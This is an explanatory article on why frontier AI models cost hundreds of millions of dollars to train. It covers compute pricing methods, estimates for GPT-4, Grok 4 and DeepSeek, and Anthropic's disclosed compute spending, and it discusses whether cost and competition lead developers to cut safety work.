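# Why frontier AI training costs over $100 million, and whether cost and competition favour speed over safety

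## How a frontier AI company spends its money

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Frontier developers include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google, the maker of Gemini. Their main products are large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code using an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training means running the program over vast amounts of text and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. For the strongest models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developing them and running them for users costs billions a year.

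AI developers themselves warn that the technology could do grave harm. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so at length in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the cost of development, combined with competition between companies, leads developers to spend money on speed that they would otherwise spend on safety. Much of that disagreement depends on what the money buys and how long a company takes to earn it back.

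GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is one example. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), published with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates its costs and revenue from press reports and company statements. OpenAI publishes no accounts for single models, so the estimates cover everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model.

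### Before release

Spending starts with chips, well before training begins. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. That equipment draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, make up 60% of the total cost of owning the site. The rest goes on the building, networking, substations, maintenance, staff and power. Electricity costs less than public debate might suggest, at roughly $0.6 billion a year on Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and load.

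A chip outlasts any one model, so a developer charges each job only for the share of the chip's useful life that it uses. This charge is the job's amortised cost. For a training run that occupies a chip for three months of a five-year life, it is a twentieth of the chip's purchase price. Amortised cost depends heavily on the chip's expected useful life. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

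Many developers rent computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company that exists only to buy racks of Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic did not need to have the full purchase price available, but it took on a fixed schedule of payments. Cloud contracts often include a similar obligation, called a minimum purchase commitment, which requires the developer to pay for a stated amount of computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 on such terms, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess the demand for models that do not yet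 exist.

Once a company has chips, its researchers run experiments. They try an idea on a small model, repeat the test at larger scales, generate synthetic data (text that existing models write for new ones to learn from), and sometimes train whole models that the company never releases. R&D compute covers all of this work and the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The exploration is expensive because nobody at the frontier knows in advance which ideas will work.

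The final run has two parts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a small unit of text, code or image that is often a word or part of one. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and decline dangerous requests. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Chips can't sustain their peak speed for months because they have to wait for data and for other chips. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is called utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training, and less for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training in which the model spends much of its time generating answers. They calculate the chip-hours a run needs by dividing its total FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour at that utilisation. They then multiply the chip-hours by the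 price of a chip-hour, so halving utilisation doubles the cost of the run.

Final training runs for frontier models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months.

Staff are also expensive. According to figures collected by Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in stock during 2025 and had between 3,000 and 4,000 staff for most of the second half of that year. In the four months before GPT-5 came out, the company spent around $5 billion on R&D of every kind. GPT-5 had earned nothing by then, though older products were bringing in money.

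### Release and serving

Businesses mostly pay to use a model by the token, and individuals by monthly subscription. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer their requests. GPT-5 and the products around it brought in about $6 billion during its four months as OpenAI's leading model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI spent $4 billion of that on serving, about $1 billion on staff, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on offices, lawyers and administration. It roughly broke even before counting R&D and the 20% of revenue it reportedly pays Microsoft under a separate agreement.

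The $2 billion left after serving is a gross margin of about 30%. The serving margin, by contrast, is the share of revenue left after paying only for the compute that serves *paying* customers. Between 40 and 50% of OpenAI's serving bill went on free ChatGPT users. Excluding them, OpenAI's serving margin for 2025 was about two thirds ($13.1 billion of revenue against some $4.5 billion of compute for paying users). Whether to count free use as a cost of serving or as advertising is a matter of judgement, and that choice alone can make quoted margins differ widely.

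Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, have both suggested that each model earns back its own development cost and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs more. Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-5 made $2 billion in gross profit, which did not cover its $5 billion of R&D. At that pace it would have needed ten months to do so, but OpenAI replaced it in December, after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The comparison is rough, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no clear rule for assigning research to one model rather than another, and some of what OpenAI learned in 2025 will have gone into later models.

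### Fixed, sunk and marginal cost

A fixed cost stays the same regardless of how much a company sells. OpenAI would have spent the $5 billion on R&D however many people used GPT-5. Leases and minimum purchase commitments are also fixed, while most revenue rises and falls with use. Anthropic lists this mismatch among its business risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

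A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. By the day of release, the whole cost of developing GPT-5 was sunk. On ordinary economic reasoning, a company deciding whether to hold a finished model back for another month of tests should ignore what the model cost to train and compare the cost of the extra month with what the tests might prevent. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training does not by itself make waiting more expensive, so it is not enough to show that companies rush their releases.

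A company has not yet paid the cash for its purchase commitments, but it cannot avoid doing so, and it owes the same sum whether it releases a model in March or in April. These commitments can still influence the release date, because a company whose revenue comes in late may be unable to pay at all. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei said in a podcast in early 2026 that a company that had bought compute for tenfold annual growth would go bankrupt if growth was only fivefold.

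Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as serving another million tokens. When chips are idle, it is little more than the cost of electricity. When every chip is busy, the company must take capacity from something else or buy more at short notice. Anthropic bought more in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, adding $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those of its long-term contracts.

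### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the staff, compute and time that a developer spends on reducing the harm a model may do. It includes research on questions such as why models deceive users and how to read their internal workings. Before release, staff and outside experts test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the developer then has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. After release, the developer relies chiefly on classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and on monitoring for misuse. Safety investment also includes security, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, because a stolen model runs without its maker's safeguards.

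Delay is also a cost, even though no one bills the company for it. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the prospectus that disclosed the delay, Anthropic also told investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors.

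These activities compete with capability work for the same resources. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and adds that customers consistently want more than it has. Chips running safety tests are therefore unavailable for serving customers or training the next model. The activities also compete for staff, since an engineer who can find out how a model misbehaves can usually also make it more capable. A classifier adds a little compute to every request it screens, which raises marginal cost. Testing happens when delay is most expensive, after the developer has paid for the model and before the model has earned anything.

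Post-training that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. During a month's delay, a company can still use its chips for experiments or customers. This overlap between safety and commercial spending makes safety investment hard to measure from outside. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, covered R&D compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, with no separate category for safety.

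### The argument in dispute

The worry that cost and competition favour speed over safety rests on a chain of four claims. Development is expensive, so a developer needs a lot of revenue. Revenue depends on having a model at or near the frontier. Rivals are close behind, so a lead lasts only months. A company therefore loses more by delaying than it gains from the extra safety.

GPT-5 led only briefly, which supports the claim that rivals are close. Imitation also costs less than discovery, because a competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments, though Denain and Wu found only inconclusive signs of this in the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai. Imitators still need about three months for a new training run, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the leaders move ahead in that time.

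Revenue seems to depend only partly on having the best models. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% that quarter, compared with about 140% the quarter before. Falling behind seems to have slowed its growth, though there may have been other causes, and customers did not leave en masse. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use its models to build better ones.

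Whether a developer gains by delaying a release for more testing depends on how the income it would lose compares with the accident losses it would avoid. GPT-5 and its companion products earned OpenAI around $0.5 billion a month after serving costs. A month's delay would have cost less than that, because the older models would have gone on selling, or more, if customers who left for a rival never came back. Take $0.5 billion as a round figure and suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious accident would cost the developer $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and the world as a whole $200 billion. Another month of testing then pays for itself for the developer only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 2.5 percentage points, while for the world a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. The gap between the two thresholds reflects what economists call an externality,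 a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it and that the decider does not pay. If every company reasons this way and expects its rivals to do the same, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because the others may, and all end up with less of it than they would jointly choose.

Some people think competition and cost erode safety. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety. Others think markets reward safety because customers, insurers and courts penalise careless developers, and Amodei argues that companies can compete on safety and still prosper. A third group thinks high costs restrain the race, because few companies can afford to enter it and a small number of rivals with comfortable profits can more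 easily wait.

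## Why one training run costs more than $100 million

All three positions assume that frontier models are very expensive to train. Denain and Wu's method of pricing a final training run comes down to one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations that one chip completes in an hour, which has 3,600 seconds.

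Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in training. At 35% utilisation, it completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula, a run of that size takes about 400 million chip-hours and costs about $800 million.

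Outsiders can rarely observe either the utilisation or the price, and the answer moves a long way with both. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100-class chips, the formula gives these costs:

| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 35% | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

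Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3. Their range for pre-training utilisation stops at 35% because they assume that the Chinese developers they studied train on the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. Using eight-bit numbers, which are less precise, doubles the H100's peak speed to almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer that can train this way without harming the model or lowering utilisation halves the cost of the run.

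### Why frontier models need so much compute

Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are used on any one token, so the formula counts only those parameters.

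OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies about 300 billion tokens of text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies nearly 16 trillion tokens. Meta's model was a little more than twice the size and was trained on about 50 times as much text, so it needed about 120 times the compute.

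Developers pay for this growth because of scaling laws. Researchers have found across many training runs that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly but slowly as parameters, data and compute increase. Each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) explains that parameters and data have to grow together, because a larger body of text holds more patterns and a model needs more parameters to capture them. Compute rises with both, so doubling parameters and data quadruples it.

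Reinforcement learning adds to the computation required. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory while its arithmetic units stand idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for this stage in their main text, but only 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost about $560 million, compared with about $160 million at 35%.

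In 2024 this stage was probably still small. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, Epoch AI estimated that it took between 1 and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. A developer that raises that share pays more for every operation it adds.

### Three ways to price the same run

Many of the public figures for training costs go back to one study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered chip counts, training times and hardware prices for models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release, and priced them in three ways. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the results, gives a sample of up to 45 models, while a later revision of *The Rising Costs* uses 41.

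The study's preferred method adds the cost of electricity to the amortised cost of the hardware, which is the value the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, and the study assumes a fall of about 28% in the first year. Nvidia's A100, for example, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that to $30,000, and a new chip at that price loses about $1.10 of value an hour. If training starts two years later, the chip has already lost almost half its value, and the hourly loss drops to about $0.60.

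The rental method multiplies chip-hours by the price a cloud company charges for the chip. That price also covers the building, the electricity and the company's profit, and the estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think this method overstates what frontier developers pay, since most of them own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud provider.

The third method estimates the cost of a model's whole development, including staff and the compute for experiments. It takes much more work, so Cottier and colleagues applied it only to GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total, research staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. Much of the staff cost is company shares, and excluding them, staff account for 19 to 33%. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, for which Google listed 941 contributors.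 Cottier and colleagues suspect it is too high.

The estimated cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, depends heavily on the method used. The final run cost about $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity. At rental prices, it cost an estimated $78 million, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in Smart AI Trends (2026). Buying the hardware cost much more, about $800 million, because the run needed the whole cluster but used only a small part of its useful life.

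In the paper's conclusion, "over $100 million" refers to the *total* cost of developing a frontier model. For GPT-4, hardware for experiments and training cost $90 million across the project, and staff costs brought the total above $100 million. The final run alone cost less than half that total by the preferred method, though people often apply the "over $100 million" figure to it.

The gap between methods is wider still for some other models:

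| Model | Lost hardware value and energy | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $78 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $50 million | $170 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | $191 million |

Gemini Ultra was trained on TPUs, chips that Google designs and does not sell, so nobody outside Google knows exactly what they cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a fourth-generation TPU cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable chip would have sold for about $12,100. They used a figure in between, roughly $5,000. They say their cost estimates may be wrong by a factor of five in either direction for models trained on TPUs, and by a factor of three or four for other models. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is also uncertain. It is based on second-hand reports and has the lowest confidence rating in Epoch's database, "speculative".

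Cottier and colleagues could check their cost-estimation methods against two models whose developers published enough information. Meta reported paying $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours to train OPT-175B, or about $2 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million for that run, and the preferred method gives $0.7 million. BLOOM, a model built by an international research collaboration, probably cost about $1.2 million to train. The rental method gives $2 million for BLOOM, and the preferred method gives $0.8 million. Both models are small and old by frontier standards, but the results suggest that the preferred method underestimates costs.

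The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the rate. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier run had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rental method gives 2.5. If costs rise 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive publicly announced run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

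### What goes into the price of a chip-hour

In a May 2026 model, Epoch AI estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. This includes a return on the capital invested, so each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the annual cost, while each dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents because buildings last longer.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, which gives a rough way to convert the model's cost per gigawatt into a price per chip-hour. If every chip were busy all year, an H100's worth of computing would cost about $1.50 an hour, including about 90 cents for servers (60% of the total) and about 11 cents for electricity. A rental price of $2 would leave 50 cents to cover idle hours and the cloud company's profit.

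The electricity figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, whose training used about 310 gigawatt-hours over 246 million chip-hours, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. At the data-centre model's price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, that also costs about 11 cents. Doubling electricity prices would therefore add only about 5% to the cost of a $2 chip-hour.

Networking costs more than electricity. Thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so slow connections would leave them idle. Cottier and colleagues estimate that, on average, chips account for 44% of a run's hardware and energy cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, connections between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports estimates by the broker Bernstein, puts switches at about 3% of a data centre's budget, and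 network cards, specialised network processors and copper cables at 2 to 3% each. Bernstein's total also includes generators, transformers and cooling, which Cottier and colleagues leave out, so each networking item is a smaller share of it.

Memory is the largest expense within the chip. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data, rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The processor accounts for about 13%, and the packaging that joins it to the memory for 15%. Newer chips hold more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, compared with 141 in the older H200.

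When memory gets more expensive, the price of a chip-hour rises by a smaller percentage, because developers also pay for servers, networking, buildings and the chip designer's mark-up. If estimates for Google's TPUs are a guide, that mark-up can be several times the cost of manufacture.

### Why cheaper chips and better methods have not lowered the bill

According to Epoch AI, an average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Training methods have improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year, though the figure could be anywhere from two to six. Even with a more cautious estimate of 35% a year for hardware, the two together make a model of fixed ability about four times cheaper to train each year. At that pace, a model as capable as GPT-4 would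 have cost less than $1 million to train by 2026.

Frontier training costs rise because developers spend efficiency savings on larger runs to build more capable models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and most of that growth comes from higher spending. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase cost of training hardware rose about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.35 for better hardware and 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.7, close to the observed growth, although the rates cover different periods.

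Better methods also make each additional dollar of compute more productive, which gives developers more reason to buy more. A developer that used better methods to spend less on training would be selling a model that others could soon match for a fraction of the price.

But compute can't fully replace good methods. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people in the field suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had found through experiments.

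Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit of about nine months around 2027. A longer run would tie the developer to ageing chips and methods, while a rival that started later could use better ones. Once runs stop getting longer, using more compute will require more chips at once. The 400 million chip-hours in the worked example would occupy about 60,000 chips for nine months. Finishing in 100 days would require about 167,000 chips, almost three times as many, all in place at the start.

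### Estimates for the models of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It got the same figure from rental prices of about $2 per chip-hour and from lost hardware value plus electricity. The worked example gave $800 million for the same number of operations because it assumed lower utilisation. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, H100s would need to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. If xAI trained entirely in eight-bit numbers, about 29% of the eight-bit peak would be enough, which is close to the bottom of that range. The operation count or the chip-hours may also be wrong, since both come largely from statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

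For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, the lowest values give $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even on cautious assumptions, a final run can cost more than $100 million before counting staff or experiments.

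Such runs are becoming more common. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $160 million at the prices in the worked example. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in Epoch's database above that level. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

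Much less is known about 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts it at roughly ten times GPT-4's. As of October 2026, nobody had published a well-documented estimate of the compute used to train the year's leading closed models, whose parameters the developers do not disclose. The record has probably stood for more than a year because companies disclose too little for anyone to update it.

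Grok 4 cost more than the trend found by Cottier and colleagues would predict. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $300 million by July 2025, well short of Grok 4's $490 million. The same growth from Grok 4 would bring the cost of the most expensive run to about $1.8 billion by the start of 2027. A billion-dollar run by then is therefore plausible, and one may already have taken place, but no public estimate confirms it. Amodei said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, reaches that sum only near the top of Epoch AI's ranges.

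### The DeepSeek figures

The best-known low figures come from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company counted 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and priced them at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. It later put the cost of training R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, at about $294,000.

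The V3 figure is consistent with the formula. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, that costs $5.3 million. DeepSeek spent little mainly because the run was small by frontier standards, with Grok 4 using about 150 times as much compute.

V3's low cost was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, GPT-4's $40 million would have fallen to about $3.5 million by then. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is somewhat higher, but V3 was also more capable, and the GPT-4 and V3 figures were calculated differently.

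DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and the experiments used to choose the model's design. The figure also leaves out staff and the cost of buying hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at $30,000 each, including servers and networking. The $294,000 for R1 covers even less, because R1 began as a copy of V3 and went through further post-training. Epoch AI counts the two as one model for this reason. Anyone starting from nothing would have to pay for both, about $5.9 million.

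DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 is the rental cost of one final training run, while the "over $100 million" for GPT-4 is the cost of the entire development project. The comparable figure for GPT-4 is its estimated rental cost of $78 million, about 14 times the V3 figure.

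## What a developer pays beyond the final training run

GPT-4's $78 million and DeepSeek's $5.6 million each cover a single training run, but developers buy far more computing than that. Denain and Wu start from an earlier estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their R&D compute spending, which made it possible to check whether OpenAI was an unusual case.

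### The final run's share of R&D compute

The listing documents contain each company's total but no figure for final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated that cost themselves. They took the training FLOP of each released model from Epoch AI's database, filled gaps with their own estimates, and converted it into dollars with the formula for pricing a run. A developer pays for a model's research some months before the model comes out, so they matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released between January and December 2025.

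| Developer | R&D compute | Final runs (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

The estimated cost of the same run differs by a factor of almost five between the extremes that Denain and Wu allow for chip-hour price and pre-training utilisation. Each of their 50,000 simulations used one price and one level of utilisation for all models, because they think both depend mostly on market conditions. Errors therefore do not cancel out across a developer's models.

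MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's training runs but still counts Hailuo's research in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total covers only rented computing, not work on the company's own machines.

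The final run's share of spending also differs from its share of computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail, engineers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between tests. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of the final run, a final run that took 10% of the money would perform about 18% of the computation.

The rest of the money goes on the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that come before a final run, and on basic research not tied to a particular model. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on this work for every dollar it spent on final runs. If any of the three shares held for xAI, whose final run for Grok 4 cost $490 million, the company would have spent between $2 billion and $5 billion on R&D compute, though it may well have experimented less than its rivals.

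This changes what a developer gives up when it spends on safety. A final run occupies a large cluster for months and is hard to interrupt, but a company can reassign the chips it uses for experiments from week to week. Most R&D spending can be redirected in this way, so safety experiments compete with all other proposed experiments for the same chips.

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that imitators can skip experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of a large campaign of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, a higher count than for DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. But Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

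### How Anthropic divides its compute

Much better figures became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic made public its prospectus, filed on form S-1. In the first half of the year the company took in $16.286 billion of revenue and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic also reports the cost of serving paying customers. It does not disclose how much of the remainder goes on research, so Tom's Hardware estimated it by subtraction:

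| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

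On these figures, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went on developing models and on its own use of Claude, up from about 52% a year earlier. The Financial Times similarly found that about a quarter of the company's computing serves paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish account of its reporting. Between the two half-years, revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, so Anthropic's serving margin rose steeply. Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

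Anthropic's internal use of Claude makes the $5.93 billion estimate hard to interpret. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Running finished models has therefore become part of the cost of building new ones. The estimate also combines final runs with experiments. If final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of the total, as at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic would have spent between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion on them in six months. The published figures don't confirm this.

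The prospectus also provides a check on older estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI had used figures from The Information, a technology news site, to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving. The company's own total was $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes. The estimate was therefore about 7% too low, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about single training runs.

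### The third-quarter bill

In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for July to September 2026, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) explains. A figure of about $5 billion also circulates, but it covers only capacity that Anthropic had secured through short-term commitments. Other numbers from the company are consistent with the larger total. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), compute took 58% of the quarter's revenue of nearly $17 billion, which comes to $9.8 billion, and the bill for the first nine months was roughly $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half from that leaves $9.9 billion.

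It is less clear how the $5 billion fits into the quarter. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), so the increase was only $4.3 billion. Anthropic may already have been renting some short-term capacity in the spring, or part of the $5 billion may be due later.

The purchase interrupted a long fall in Anthropic's compute costs relative to revenue. They had dropped from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58%. The purchase and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

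### Why developers order capacity so far ahead

Anthropic needed short-term capacity because it had ordered too little in 2025. Most capacity is booked 12 to 18 months ahead, so the company placed most of its orders for the third quarter of 2026 in roughly the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter of 2025 its revenue was $376 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Eighteen months later it was about 45 times as much. Few companies have to forecast demand through such rapid growth, and Amodei has called compute his company's biggest business dilemma.

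A supplier cannot provide a large cluster at short notice because it needs a building, a grid connection and chips that other customers also want. It often has to borrow to pay for them. A customer who promises to pay for years makes that borrowing easier and in return gets a lower price than on the short-term market. Anthropic warns investors about delays over permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages. It also warns that some partners may fail to raise the money for the chips they have promised, as The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports.

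Because of the delay, compute spending in any quarter depends mainly on the demand the company forecast more than a year earlier. The bill stays the same if demand falls short of that forecast. If demand exceeds it, revenue rises while the bill stays nearly the same until the company buys more compute at short notice, which explains part of Anthropic's improvement between early 2025 and mid-2026.

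### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

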